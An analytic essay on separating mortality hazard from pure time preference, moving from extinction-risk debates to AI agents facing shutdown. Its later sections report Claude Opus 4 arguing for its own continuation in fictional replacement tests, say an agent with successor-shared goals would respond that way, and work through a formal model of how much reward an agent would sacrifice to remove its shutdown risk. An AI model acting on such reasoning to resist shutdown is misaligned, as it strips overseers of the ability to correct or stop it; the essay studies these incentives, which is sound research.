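The three agents below all have an effective discount rate of 2 percent, so they make the same choices between dated payoffs. The table shows what each would gain from a treatment that permanently halves its hazard.

| ρ | h | Value of life before | Value of life after | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 50 | 100 | 50 |
| 1% | 1% | 50 | 66.7 | 16.7 |
| 2% | 0 | 50 | 50 | 0 |

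The treatment changes h but not ρ, so its value depends on how much of the 2 percent is hazard. How much agents will pay for safety can therefore help an observer separate ρ from h, which choices between dated payoffs can't do.

The observer also has to know how bad each agent thinks termination is. The table was calculated with termination worth zero. If the agent with 1 percent of each valued it at −2 units a year, being alive would be worth 3 units a year more than being dead, and the agent would give up 50 units for the treatment, as much as the patient agent would.

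The patient agent in the opening example had 100 units to spend and a 3 percent yearly chance of dying. A treatment that halved that chance would raise its life expectancy from about 33 years to 67. The treatment is worth 100 units if each year of life brings the agent more than 3 units of well-being. We can't tell whether it does from the agent's discount factor of 0.97 alone.

### Temporary cuts, permanent cuts and complete removal

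The gain from a lower hazard depends heavily on how long the reduction lasts. Suppose the agent cuts its hazard by a fraction f for one year only. Its chance of surviving that year rises by about fh, and the rest of its life is worth 1/(ρ + h), so the cut is worth about fh/(ρ + h).

For a patient agent this is f, so halving the hazard for a year is worth about half a year of life whether the hazard is 10 percent or 0.1 percent. At the higher hazard, the cut is more likely to save the agent's life, but the agent can then expect fewer remaining years, and the two effects cancel.

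A permanent cut lowers the hazard to (1 − f)h in every year. A patient agent gains

1/((1 − f)h) − 1/h = f/((1 − f)h),

which grows as h falls. The last part of a reduction is also worth far more than the first. If the hazard is 2 percent, cutting it by half adds 50 years to the agent's life expectancy, cutting it by 90 percent adds 450, and cutting it by 99 percent adds 4,950.

Removing the hazard completely raises the value of life from 1/(ρ + h) to 1/ρ, a gain of

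1/ρ − 1/(ρ + h) = h/(ρ(ρ + h)).

This gain shrinks to zero as h does if ρ is positive, but when ρ is zero the gain is infinite, however small the hazard was. The next table compares a patient agent with one whose ρ is 1 percent.

| Hazard | Halved for a year, ρ = 0 | Halved for a year, ρ = 1% | Halved for good, ρ = 0 | Halved for good, ρ = 1% | Removed, ρ = 0 | Removed, ρ = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
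| 10% | 0.5 | 0.45 | 10 | 7.6 | Infinite | 91 |
| 1% | 0.5 | 0.25 | 100 | 17 | Infinite | 50 |
| 0.1% | 0.5 | 0.05 | 1,000 | 4.3 | Infinite | 9.1 |
| 0.01% | 0.5 | 0.005 | 10,000 | 0.5 | Infinite | 1.0 |

The lower the hazard, the more the patient agent gains from permanently halving it. The other agent's gain peaks at about 17 units, when the hazard is 1.4 percent, and then declines, because halving a lower hazard mostly adds distant years that this agent cares little about.

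The infinite entries bring back the extreme sacrifices that endless lives seem to demand of a patient agent.

### Why the hazard can't go into a fixed discount rate

Suppose an analyst finds that the patient agent with a 2 percent hazard discounts at 2 percent, and enters that figure in a model as a fixed rate. If the model has no separate hazard, the treatment that halves the hazard appears worthless. If the analyst then adds the risk of death without changing the discount rate, the model counts the hazard twice. Life is then worth 1/(0.02 + 0.02), or 25 units, and the treatment raises it to 33.3, a gain of 8.3 units instead of 50. To get the right answer, the analyst has to set ρ to zero and let the treatment change S(t).

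Part of a hazard may be beyond the agent's control. A research program might, for example, halve a 2 percent hazard, but only from year 50. The agent has a 37 percent chance of living that long, so the program is worth 0.37 × 50, or about 18 units. If the initial hazard were 1 percent, the program would be worth 0.61 × 100, or 61 units. The agent should discount for the hazard it faces before the program takes effect, because the program cannot change that hazard.

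*The Paradox of Doom* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) overlooks this distinction for most of its argument. It concludes that people who come to fear extinction more will become more impatient, and so less willing to invest in preventing it.

Growiec and Prettner allow one exception to the paradox, for interventions that people believe will lower the risk. But this exception covers every intervention worth considering as a way to prevent extinction. Their model includes no such interventions because it holds the extinction hazard constant. The paradox does apply to safety work that takes effect late, like the research program above, and to ordinary investments that don't affect the hazard.

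In *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), Growiec and Prettner had already studied a hazard that people can affect, using a model of economic growth driven by advanced AI. In one version, the hazard of extinction rises with consumption toward a ceiling, so a planner who chooses faster growth also accepts more danger. If θ, the elasticity of marginal utility, is above 1, the planner tolerates very little risk however fast the growth, because extra consumption loses its value so quickly that even enormous wealth can't compensate for much danger. If θ is 1 or less, the planner tolerates much more risk, and the growth rate matters more.

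The same modeling choice can reverse a prediction about health spending. *Uncertain Lifetime, Health Investment and Welfare* (Garcia-Sanchez and Pierrard, 2023) compares two kinds of mortality. In the first, the hazard depends on age, and health spending improves life without lengthening it. In the second, the hazard depends on accumulated health problems, and spending can slow their accumulation. In simulations fitted to American data, greater uncertainty about the length of life raises health spending in the first case and lowers it in the second.

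Part of the reason is that health problems build up faster with age. If people become less certain how much ill health they can survive, while the average amount stays the same, their life expectancy falls, and so does the benefit of looking after themselves.

### High extinction risk and the value of reducing it

Many philosophers who want to prevent human extinction think the risk this century is high. Toby Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at one in six, counting both extinction and the permanent loss of humanity's potential. David Thorstad argues in *High Risk, Low Reward* (2023) that, under a wide range of assumptions, a high risk makes prevention less valuable, even though it seems to make it more urgent.

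His simplest model treats humanity as a patient agent facing a constant hazard each century. It assumes that every century is equally valuable and that every catastrophe causes extinction. At a risk of 20 percent per century, the expected future after this century is worth four times as much as one century, compared with 999 times at a risk of 0.1 percent.

Cutting this century's risk by a fraction f is worth f centuries, for the reason given above. Cutting it from 20 percent to 10 percent is worth half a century, and so is cutting it from 2 percent to 1 percent. Removing this century's risk is worth only one century, because the next century carries the same risk. An action that lowers the risk by a trillionth of its size is worth a trillionth of a century. Thorstad suggests that lifting several people out of poverty may do more good.

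Comparing equal reductions in percentage points might seem fairer, since halving a large risk is probably harder than halving a small one. On this comparison, a reduction is worth less when the risk is high. Taking one percentage point off this century's risk is worth half a century if the risk is 2 percent, but only a twentieth of a century if it is 20 percent.

If each century is better than the last, reducing risk is worth more at every level of risk, but the gap in value between low and high risk widens. Suppose the nth century, counting from the present one, is worth n² times as much as the present century. Cutting this century's risk by 10 percent is then worth 4.5 times the value of the present century if the risk is 20 percent per century, and about 50,000 times if it is 0.2 percent. The difference arises because the growth occurs in later centuries, which humanity will probably never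 reach if the risk is high.

Permanent cuts are worth more, as the formula for a patient agent implies, but a high constant risk limits their value too. Lowering the risk in every future century from 20 percent to 18 percent is worth five ninths of a century, and lowering it to 2 percent is worth 45 centuries. Removing the risk forever would have infinite value, but Thorstad knows of no proposal that could do this.

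### A dangerous period that ends

All this changes if the danger is temporary. The astronomer Carl Sagan thought that civilizations pass through a "time of perils," in which they have the technology to destroy themselves but haven't yet learned to control it, and that the survivors become much safer.

Suppose the risk is h per century for N centuries and then falls to a much lower level, h′. Cutting this century's risk by a fraction f raises the chance of surviving it by fh. Humanity must then survive the other N − 1 dangerous centuries, which has a probability of (1 − h)^(N − 1). If it does, it can expect about 1/h′ further centuries. The cut is therefore worth about

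f × h × (1 − h)^(N − 1) × 1/h′

centuries, plus a small amount for the dangerous period itself. The table gives Thorstad's results, in centuries, for a 10 percent cut when the present risk is 20 percent.

| Later risk per century | 2 dangerous centuries | 5 | 10 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 8.3 | 2.8 | 0.4 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 82 | 27 | 3.0 |

If the risk never fell, the same cut would be worth 0.1 centuries. (His text gives 160 for two dangerous centuries and a later risk of 0.1 percent, but his formula and table both give 16.)

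When the agent can reduce the hazard, a high present risk can make prevention more valuable. If only this century is dangerous, cutting its risk h by a fraction f is worth fh/h′ centuries, where h′ is the risk per century afterwards, so doubling h doubles the value of the cut. If the danger lasts longer, a higher risk increases that value only up to a point, because it also makes humanity less likely to survive the remaining dangerous centuries. With ten dangerous centuries and a later risk of 0.1 percent per century, a 10 percent cut in this century's risk is worth 1.7 centuries if the present risk is 2 percent, 3.9 if it is 10 percent and 2.8 if it is 20 percent.

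Thorstad illustrates this with a person who has a 20 percent chance of dying each day. If the danger lasts for a weekend, spending a lot on protection makes sense, because a long life may follow. If it lasts for a year, the person will almost certainly die whatever they do, and might as well enjoy the time left.

So the value of prevention depends on whether the danger will soon pass, and Thorstad doubts that it will. If new technology makes the present dangerous, more powerful technology could make the future more dangerous still. Sagan and Ord hope that humanity will grow wiser, but Thorstad finds too little detail in their accounts to support a drop in risk of several orders of magnitude.

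Settling other planets would protect people against asteroids, but Ord puts all natural risks together at only about one in 10,000 per century. A small Mars colony would offer little protection against an engineered pandemic or a hostile AI.

Thorstad takes Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2020 growth model most seriously. In it, risk rises with consumption and falls with safety spending, and richer societies spend more on safety because they have more to lose and less use for extra consumption. Thorstad objects that the largest risks come from technology rather than consumption, and that safety research can itself be dangerous, since a machine that deflects asteroids away from Earth could also aim them at it. Countries may also spend too little on safety because much of the benefit goes to others.

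He sets aside the argument that advanced AI could end the dangerous period by managing the other risks. The omission is significant because some of his critics rely on that possibility.

### What the critics answer

Matthew Rendall argues in *Extinction risk and longtermism* (2024) against starting from a constant risk. Some dangers, such as asteroids, recur for as long as humanity exists, but others, such as the arrival of an AI far more capable than people, may come only once. If humanity survives that transition, or if such an AI turns out to be impossible, the risk may not return, so a model that repeats it every century exaggerates the chance of extinction.

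Rendall also thinks there is a 5 or 10 percent chance that something will secure humanity's long-term survival. He calls this a subjective judgment, but the result doesn't depend much on the exact figure. A 5 percent chance of the case where the cut is worth 160 centuries adds 8 centuries to its value, compared with 0.1 centuries if the risk stays constant.

Chappell (2025), in *Rule High Stakes In, Not Out*, argues more generally that a hypothesis can't be ignored just because it is unproven, or even improbable. A 1 percent chance of very high stakes is enough to make the expected stakes high, unless something equally large cancels it. The time of perils hypothesis therefore still matters even if the arguments for it are inconclusive, as Thorstad had called them. This is the earlier result about unknown hazards applied to extinction, since the few cases with a low hazard contribute most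 of the expected future.

Thorstad's reply, *Epistemics (Part 10: The nontrivial probability gambit)* (2025), disputes the 1 percent. The versions of the hypothesis that give prevention its enormous value require risk to be very high now, fall by four or five orders of magnitude within a few centuries, and then stay low without exception for perhaps a million years or more. He thinks such detailed claims about the far future deserve a tiny probability until somebody argues for them at length. Defenders who appeal to small probabilities repeatedly must also multiply them, and three separate 1 percent chances multiply to one in a million.

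Chappell is right about the logic, and he says in the comments on that essay that he was making only this point, not estimating the probability. The remaining disagreement is about how quickly confidence should fall as the promised safety increases. If the later risk is ten times smaller, the cut is about ten times more valuable, so the safer future adds more to the expected value even if it is only half as likely. Thorstad's argument works only if the probability falls at least as fast as the risk, and the difficulty of predicting the far future doesn't show that it does. The separate claims may also be linked, since whatever made humanity safe might keep it safe.

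The later risk also doesn't have to fall as fast as Thorstad sometimes suggests. As shown earlier, a hazard that falls like 1/t² is enough to avoid certain extinction, and even a 1/t decline can make the expected future infinite. In the discussion of *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* (2022), an earlier version of his argument, Thorstad says that avoiding certain extinction requires, in most models, a risk that falls exponentially or faster forever. A commenter on Chappell's essay had objected that a very long future requires absurdly small risks in later centuries, but withdrew the objection after noticing what a 1/t decline implies.

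Commenters on the 2022 version also disagreed about how to expect risk to change over time. One pointed out that humanity's long survival implies a low risk in the past. If the risk is high now, it must either stay high or fall again, and neither is obviously more likely. Another replied that the risk might rise steadily, oscillate or change at random, and that many of these patterns support expecting it to stay high. That commenter doubted that anyone could settle this without looking closely at technology, which seems right.

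Suppose humanity faces a 20 percent risk in each of the next two centuries and, if it survives, then has 100 safe centuries. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth, to 18 percent, is worth about 1.6 centuries, some 16 times its value under a constant risk. This modest period of safety makes the cut much more valuable, but not enough to support the claim Thorstad set out to challenge, that its value is astronomical.

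Thorstad suggests that people who resist giving the far future overwhelming importance could rely on a high extinction risk instead of pure time preference. The two approaches give similar answers only while the risk stays high. A planner with a pure time preference of 20 percent a century values even a safe future at about 5 centuries, so cutting a 20 percent risk to 18 percent is worth at most about 0.1 centuries. A patient planner who expects the danger to end in two centuries, and the risk to be 0.01 percent a century after that, values the same cut at 160 centuries.

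## Whether an AI agent facing shutdown is impatient

An AI agent that its developer might shut down is in much the same position as a patient agent that might die. If it cares only about payoffs it receives while running, and can't change the risk of shutdown, it will take smaller payoffs sooner. That behavior is impatient, but the agent has no pure time preference, because it would wait if somebody guaranteed that it would keep running. Many goals that people might give an AI agent also concern what happens after it is shut down, and an agent with such a goal may discount much less. The discount factor that developers used in training doesn't settle whether the agent is impatient.

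### The discount factor in training

In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error which actions bring reward. Its designers choose the discount factor γ and can use it to represent termination. *Unifying task specification in reinforcement learning* (White, 2016) gives every transition between states its own discount factor from 0 to 1. The weight on a reward is the product of the factors on all the transitions before it, so a single factor of 0 gives every later reward zero weight.

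In White's simplest example, an agent moves along a row of three states and loses a point at each step until it steps off the end. The older method then sends the agent into an extra state like Mansour's black hole. White instead sends it back to the start and gives that transition a discount factor of 0. Both methods give the same total for each attempt, but White's lets the agent begin its next attempt without passing through an extra state.

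For a risk-neutral agent, a factor of 0.1 has the same effect as a 90 percent chance of termination at that transition. But White also uses such factors where there is no risk of termination, only to help an agent find a better route. In one example, a simulated taxi must collect and deliver a passenger, and it loses extra points for turning, especially with the passenger on board. With a factor of 0 at the pickup, the taxi takes the route to the passenger that loses the fewest points and ignores which way it will be facing afterward. With a factor of 0.1, it takes that direction into account and finishes with −7.7 points instead of −8.

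Pitis (2019), in *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning*, moves further from the survival interpretation. He derives a discount factor from seven axioms of rational choice and lets it depend on the state and action. The factor may sometimes exceed 1, as long as the agent discounts in the long run, so it can't always be a probability of survival.

Designers also choose γ for practical reasons. *Taylor Expansions of Discount Factors* (Tang, Rowland and colleagues, 2021) points out that researchers commonly train simulated robots with γ = 0.99, which gives an effective horizon of 100 steps, and then evaluate them on total undiscounted reward over 1,000 steps. A γ of 0.999 would match that evaluation better but rarely works well, possibly because estimates of future reward become too noisy. A lower γ can also improve learning when data are scarce.

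If the discount factor of 0.99 were the robot's chance of surviving each step, the robot would have about a 1 in 23,000 chance of lasting 1,000 steps, but it actually lasts that long unless it falls over.

Training with γ also gives a system no experience of shutdown. *Reinforcement Learning with Random Time Horizons* (Ribera Borrell, Richter and Schütte, 2025) notes that discounting and random termination are equivalent only in expectation. A 1 percent chance of termination per step would end half of all training runs within 69 steps, while a γ of 0.99 ends none of them. The best policy is the same in both cases, but only the system trained with random termination has runs that end early. Any beliefs a system has about shutdown must come from what it observes or reads, so a language model trained with γ = 1 may know more about shutdown than a robot trained with γ = 0.99, which may have no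 concept of it.

Training with a low discount factor γ could leave a system with a tendency to favor early rewards. If that tendency persisted after the system learned that nobody would shut it down, it would be closer to pure time preference than to survival discounting. Designers can also count the risk of shutdown twice. If they set γ to 0.99 to allow for a 1 percent chance of shutdown at each step, and then simulate the same risk in training, the effective discount factor is about 0.98.

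### Three kinds of goal

Suppose an AI agent maintains a large database, and each day there is a 1 percent chance that its developer will shut it down, whatever the agent does. If the agent has no pure time preference, how much it discounts depends on what it is trying to achieve.

The agent might receive a reward for each day the database is accurate, but only while the agent is running. In that case, its rewards stop at shutdown, so survival discounting applies in full. An accurate database 100 days from now has a weight of 0.37, even if the agent does all the work today.

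The agent might instead care about the state of the database whether or not the agent itself is still running. Like the forester who only wants her oak to stand, it would then be in a hurry to act but would give full weight to the results of its early actions, however late those results come.

The agent might instead have a goal that copies of itself, or a successor, would also pursue. Shutdown then matters only if none of them continues the work. Suppose that at each shutdown there is a 95 percent chance that an equally good successor takes over. The chance that the work stops on a given day is then 0.01 × 0.05, or 0.05 percent, which lengthens the effective horizon from 100 days to 2,000.

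| Work happens | Benefit comes | Reward stops at shutdown | Lasting result | Goal shared with successors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today | In 100 days | 0.37 | 1 | 1 |
| In 100 days | In 100 days | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.95 |
| In 100 days | In 200 days | 0.13 | 0.37 | 0.95 |

Suppose the agent can correct 95 errors today, or spend ten days building a tool and then correct 100. If it wants a lasting result and has no successor, building the tool yields 90 corrections on average, so it corrects the 95 errors today. If successors would probably finish the job, the average rises to 99.5, so the agent builds the tool.

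If a successor is certain to take over but does the work only 80 percent as well, work planned for day 100 is worth 0.37 + 0.63 × 0.8, or 0.87, of the same work done today. This figure never drops below 0.8 however long the delay, so no constant discount rate can reproduce it.

Copies help only against shutdowns that affect each copy independently. With ten copies, each facing its own 1 percent daily hazard, there is a 99 percent chance that at least one is still running after 100 days. If the developer would shut down all ten together, the chance is 37 percent, the same as for a single agent. A replacement that would undo the agent's work is worse than no replacement, because even the results of early actions then depend on when the shutdown comes.

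### What counts as termination for a language model

It is fairly clear when a robot with a single body has stopped. It is harder to tell when a language model has, because its weights (the numbers that training produces) can run in thousands of conversations at once. At least four events might count as its termination.

| Event | What stops | What can continue |
|---|---|---|
| End of a task or conversation | One run of the model | Other runs of the same model |
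| Retirement | Ordinary access to the model | The stored weights, and sometimes limited use |
| Replacement | The model's role | The same work, done by a newer model |
| Deletion of the weights | Every future run of the model | Its past results, and other models with similar goals |

The timescales differ widely. A conversation may last a few minutes. Anthropic released its model Claude Opus 3 in March 2024 and retired it 22 months later, on January 5, 2026. Deletion may be much further off. In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), Anthropic promised to keep the weights of all publicly released models, and of models it deploys for significant internal use from then on, for at least as long as the company exists. In *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, thezvi described these steps as beyond anything seen at other AI labs.

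Anthropic also committed to interviewing models when it retires them and recording any preferences they have about future models, but not to acting on those preferences. One reason was safety, because Claude Opus 4 had argued for its own continued existence in fictional tests where it faced replacement, especially by a model that didn't share its values. An agent should respond this way if it has a goal that a successor with the same values would also pursue, though behavior in a fictional scenario is weak evidence of a goal.

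Opus 3's retirement has so far been only partial. Anthropic kept the model available to paying users of its website and, on request, to developers, according to *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*. It did not promise the same for every model, because the cost grows roughly in proportion to the number of models it serves. In August 2026, Anthropic still listed researchers' loss of access among the downsides of retirement in *Model deprecations*, and said it hoped to make past models public again "at some point."

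A model can't act while its weights are only stored, so preserving them may change an agent's discounting very little. Suppose a model has a 30 percent chance of still being in service on some future date and, if it has been retired, a 10 percent chance of running again on that date. The chance that it can act then is 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.1, or 0.37, compared with 0.3 without preservation.

If retirement is the only danger, announcing its date makes the survival curve S(t) stay at 1 until that date and then drop to 0. A patient model whose payoffs stop at retirement has no reason to discount anything before that date and gives no weight to anything after it.

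In its retirement interview, Opus 3 wrote that it was "at peace" with retiring but hoped its "spark" would endure in later models. Taken at face value, this is a hope that successors could fulfill. *Existential Indifference* (2026) examined whether such calm depends on having a successor. Claude Opus 4.7 answered a prompt about termination 100 times, and these answers were compared with its answers to a prompt about replacement. The termination answers averaged only 0.08 on a measure meant to rise when the model writes from a position of loss. The model repeatedly wrote that it could not find anyone who would lose anything. The study concludes that the model's indifference to ending doesn't require a successor.

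A model that is indifferent to shutdown may still discount later payoffs by the full risk of being shut down before it receives them. When its choice between an earlier and a later payoff doesn't change that risk, the value it assigns to shutdown doesn't affect the choice.

### One percent per step or per day

A hazard of 1 percent means little without a unit of time. The table is for an agent that takes one step every ten seconds.

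| Hazard | Effective horizon | Chance of lasting an hour | Chance of lasting a day | Chance of lasting 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% per step | 17 minutes | 3% | Practically none | Practically none |
| 1% per hour | 4 days | 99% | 79% | 0.07% |
| 1% per day | 100 days | 99.96% | 99% | 74% |

If the chance of shutdown is 1 percent per step, an hour-long task that pays only on completion has to be worth about 37 times as much as an immediate payoff. At 1 percent per day, it has to be worth only slightly more than the immediate payoff, and the agent's effective horizon is 864,000 steps, which may be enough for a very large project.

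The γ that designers use in training normally applies to each step, which makes it easy to misread as the agent's estimate of its survival probability. A robot that acts 20 times a second and learned with γ = 0.99 has an effective horizon of five seconds, but this doesn't mean it expects to be destroyed in five seconds.

The effect of an agent's speed depends on whether the hazard is per day or per step. If the hazard is 1 percent per day, an agent that runs twice as fast gets twice as much done before shutdown. If each step carries a 1 percent risk, perhaps because an automatic monitor may stop the agent whenever it acts, running faster only brings the shutdown forward. An agent facing this per-step risk can also wait ten years at no risk by doing nothing, whereas a daily hazard continues while the agent is idle. Its hazard per day is therefore endogenous, because the agent can lower it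 by acting less.

### Language models in games that may end

Researchers have tested how language models respond to a known chance of termination, mostly with the repeated prisoner's dilemma, which economists also use to study people. In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) entered models in tournaments against each other and ten classic strategies, such as tit for tat, which copies the opponent's last move. Each tournament began with 24 players, two of each type, and successful types multiplied over five phases. The models knew the payoffs, the history of the match and the chance that it would end after each round. The researchers stopped any match that reached 30 rounds.

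Each player earned 3 points a round if both cooperated and 1 if both defected. A player who defected against a cooperator earned 5. As in Duffy and colleagues' experiment, a patient player whose opponent never forgives a defection should cooperate if it expects more than one further round.

| Chance of ending after each round | Expected further rounds | Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated | GPT-4o mini cooperated |
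|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8.6 | 85% | 88% |
| 25% | 3.0 | 77% | 87% |
| 75% | 0.3 | 2% | 96% |

Google's Gemini model changed its play roughly as the theory recommends. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini cooperated most in the tournament where cooperation had the least future value, but selection removed it after two phases, so its 96 percent cooperation rate there comes from only 194 decisions. Payne and Alloui-Cros ran each tournament once, and the mix of opponents changed as some types multiplied, so the rows differ in more than the hazard.

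The models also had to explain each move. In a coded sample of about 3,200 explanations, Gemini referred to the length of the game, directly or indirectly, about 95 percent of the time, and the OpenAI models did so 76 percent of the time. Payne and Alloui-Cros think this reasoning helped determine the decisions, but the evidence is mixed. At a 25 percent hazard, Gemini cooperated in 63 percent of the sampled moves where it mentioned the game's length and 82 percent of those where it didn't, but at a 10 percent hazard the two rates were almost the same. In one explanation at the 75 percent hazard, GPT-4o mini cited the high chance of the game ending but still cooperated, to build trust in case it continued.

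*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six models that are now old, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash. In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, nearly all of the newer of the six defected. Each player gets 1 point for mutual defection and 2 for mutual cooperation. When the game could continue with the same partner, the average payoff was 1.86 points a round at a continuation probability of 0.7, 1.77 at 0.8 and 1.84 at 0.9.

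Tewolde and colleagues conclude that the models' play in repeated games is insensitive to the continuation probability. This isn't a mistake by the models, because all three probabilities tested are above 0.5, which is again the threshold against an unforgiving opponent. A patient player therefore had no reason to play differently across them.

They also found that when players met a new partner every round and could see that partner's record, the average payoff fell from 1.54 to 1.32 as the continuation probability rose from 0.7 to 0.9. This result is harder to excuse, because a longer future should have made a good reputation more valuable.

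*Playing Against the Machine* (Anwar and Georgalos, 2026) cites earlier studies in which GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 barely responded to the continuation probability. In the paper's own experiment, 234 people played, most of them against GPT-5.2, with an 80 percent chance of another round. The model cooperated in the first round of at least nine games out of ten. Because the continuation probability never varied, the data can't show whether this was a cooperative habit or a sensible response to a long game.

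None of these games measures time preference with any precision. At hazard h, a player with discount factor γ per round should cooperate against the unforgiving opponent if γ(1 − h) is above one half. Gemini's cooperation at a 25 percent hazard is consistent with any γ above 0.67, and its defection at 75 percent is consistent with any γ up to 1. Testing hazards closer to 50 percent would reveal more, because a patient player (γ = 1) should switch to defection at 50 percent and one with γ = 0.9 at about 44 percent.

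In *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026) varied the discount factor γ instead. Their models played a game of helping strangers, in which gossip spreads a player's reputation, and the instructions set γ at 0.1, 0.5 or 0.99. Cooperation rose with γ, most clearly in models designed for reasoning. The experiment shows that models can act on a stated discount factor, but it did not test what factor they would use if none were stated.

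### Measured time preferences

Other studies ask language models to choose between a smaller amount of money soon and a larger amount later. In *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026) used a standard questionnaire of 27 such choices and fitted the hyperbola 1/(1 + kt). The models' values of k were below 0.005 per day, while people's are about 0.013. $100 due in 100 days is worth $43 now at the human rate and $67 at 0.005.

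This apparent patience may partly reflect a failure to take dates into account, since a model that overlooks dates will seem patient on any questionnaire where the later sum is larger. In a second test, the researchers offered $20,000 in six months or a much larger sum in ten years, and set a deadline of between one and five years, so only the smaller sum could arrive in time. About half the time, their main subject, the small model Qwen3-4B, chose the sum that would arrive too late, mostly because of the order in which the options appeared. Of 30 models, only leading commercial ones such as Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.4 and the Claude models chose correctly at least 95 percent of the time.

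The measured rate was also unstable. Asking for step-by-step reasoning made the 4-billion-parameter model favor the present more and an 8-billion-parameter model favor it less. Rios-Sialer and colleagues also altered the smaller model's internal activity while it ran, which raised the relative odds of a long-term answer by a factor of about 3.4. We can't tell from the model's choices alone whether such an intervention changes how it weighs delay or how likely it takes the later outcome to be.

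Many models may not have a discount rate at all. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) offered models larger, later payments of roughly $25, $55 and $85 at various delays. A discounter should be more willing to wait when the premium is larger or the delay shorter. Most of the models, including several designed to reason before answering, did not show this pattern.

Models may also be imitating people. *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (2025) records how a model explained its answers to a series of choices between up to 20 cents now and 20 cents in four weeks. The model wrote that it had no use for money and had estimated where a typical impatient human would switch. The explanation may not describe how the model produced its answers, but if it does, the experiment measured the model's knowledge of economics.

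The term "hazard" can also be misleading in this research. *Delay-of-Gratification as a Multi-Agent Survival Micro-benchmark for Long-Horizon LLMs* (2026) uses survival analysis to study how long models wait for a better reward. The hazard in that paper is the chance that a model gives in during the next minute, so it measures impatient behavior, not the risk of termination.

None of these studies separates hazard from preference, because none of them both varies the hazard and measures choices over time. The games do only the first, and the money questions do only the second. An experiment could do both by adapting the opening example. It would offer an AI agent 100 units now or 130 in 20 days, first with a guarantee that it will keep running and then with a 2 percent daily chance of shutdown. The agent should change its answer only if it discounts for the hazard.

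An agent that took the 130 both times would be harder to interpret, because it might expect a successor to collect the payoff or it might have ignored the risk. To find out which, the researchers would have to repeat the offer with the successor ruled out.

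## How shutdown risk and patience combine in an AI agent's incentive to avoid shutdown

The database agent in the previous section could not change its 1 percent daily chance of shutdown. If it could lower that chance, it would have a stronger incentive to do so the more patient it was, because it would have more to gain. The same was true of the medical treatment that halved a hazard.

### A model of the decision

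In *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, Saklakov (2026) describes an agent that earns a reward r at every step while it is running. Its developers shut it down with probability p at each step, and it earns nothing after shutdown. The agent also discounts later rewards by a factor γ per step, for reasons unrelated to shutdown. At any time it can act to remove the risk of shutdown permanently. The action always works, but it has a one-time cost C and takes up a step in which the agent earns no reward.

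If the agent leaves the risk alone, the value of its future is

r + γ(1 − p)r + γ²(1 − p)²r + … = r/(1 − γ(1 − p)).

If it removes the risk now, the value is

−C + γr + γ²r + … = −C + γr/(1 − γ).

Suppose that removing the risk costs nothing except the lost step. The two values are then equal when (1 − p)γ² − 2γ + 1 = 0. The only solution below 1 is (1 − √p)/(1 − p), which simplifies to

γ = 1/(1 + √p).

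An agent with γ below the threshold leaves the risk alone, because it values the one step of reward it would lose more than the benefit of removing the risk. When p is 1 percent, the threshold is 0.909. An agent with this γ would have an effective horizon of 11 steps if there were no shutdown risk, while a 1 percent hazard puts shutdown about 100 steps away on average. So an agent can have some reason to prevent shutdown even when its effective horizon is much shorter than the expected time to shutdown.

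With r set to 1, the highest cost worth paying is

C* = γ/(1 − γ) − 1/(1 − γ(1 − p)).

For γ = 0.99 and p = 1 percent, C* = 99 − 50.25 = 48.75 steps of reward. The next table gives C* for other values of γ and p. A negative value means the agent would not remove the risk even if doing so carried no penalty.

| Chance of shutdown per step | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.99 | γ = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.7 | 90 | 989 |
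| 1% | −0.2 | 48.75 | 908 |
| 0.1% | −0.9 | 8.0 | 499 |
| 0.01% | −1.0 | −0.02 | 90 |

For an agent with a fixed γ, the incentive shrinks as shutdown becomes less likely. At γ = 0.99, it falls from 48.75 steps to 8 when the risk falls from 1 percent to 0.1 percent, and it disappears at 0.01 percent. But greater patience can outweigh a lower risk. If γ rises from 0.99 to 0.999 while the risk falls from 1 percent to 0.1 percent, the incentive grows about tenfold, from 48.75 steps to 499.

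Patience has such a large effect because, when the risk is small, it increases the gain from removing that risk in two ways. A more patient agent cares more about each later reward, and it also looks further ahead, to dates by which shutdown is more likely to have happened. The gain from removing a small risk is roughly p/(1 − γ)², so a horizon ten times longer makes the gain about a hundred times larger. A completely patient agent, with γ = 1, would accept any finite loss of reward to remove any risk, as the earlier formula for removing a hazard also implies.

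The agent with γ = 0.9 and a 0.1 percent risk gives a reward one step away a weight of 0.9 × 0.999, or 0.8991. So does the agent with γ = 0.999 and a 10 percent risk. The two make the same choices between payoffs at different times when those payoffs don't affect the risk, and both look very impatient. Yet the first wouldn't remove its risk for free, while the second would give up 989 steps of reward to do so. Impatient behavior is therefore no evidence that an agent will accept shutdown.

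Saklakov also claims more generally, citing a theorem by Alexander Turner and colleagues, that an agent indifferent to human control has an incentive to prevent shutdown under almost any reward function. The formula for γ contradicts this, since at a 1 percent risk an agent with γ below 0.909 has no such incentive, however large r is. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) notes that Turner and colleagues' argument about shutdown relies on a result without discounting. It also objects that what most rearrangements of an agent's values would favor is little evidence of what that agent will do.

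### What the model leaves out

Saklakov assumes that an attempt to remove the risk always succeeds. With γ = 0.99 and a 1 percent risk, leaving the risk alone is worth 50.25 and a successful attempt is worth 99 before costs. If attempts could fail and failure led to immediate shutdown, a costless attempt would be worthwhile only if its chance of success were above 51 percent. At a 0.1 percent risk, the chance would have to be above 92 percent, because the agent has more to lose by failing.

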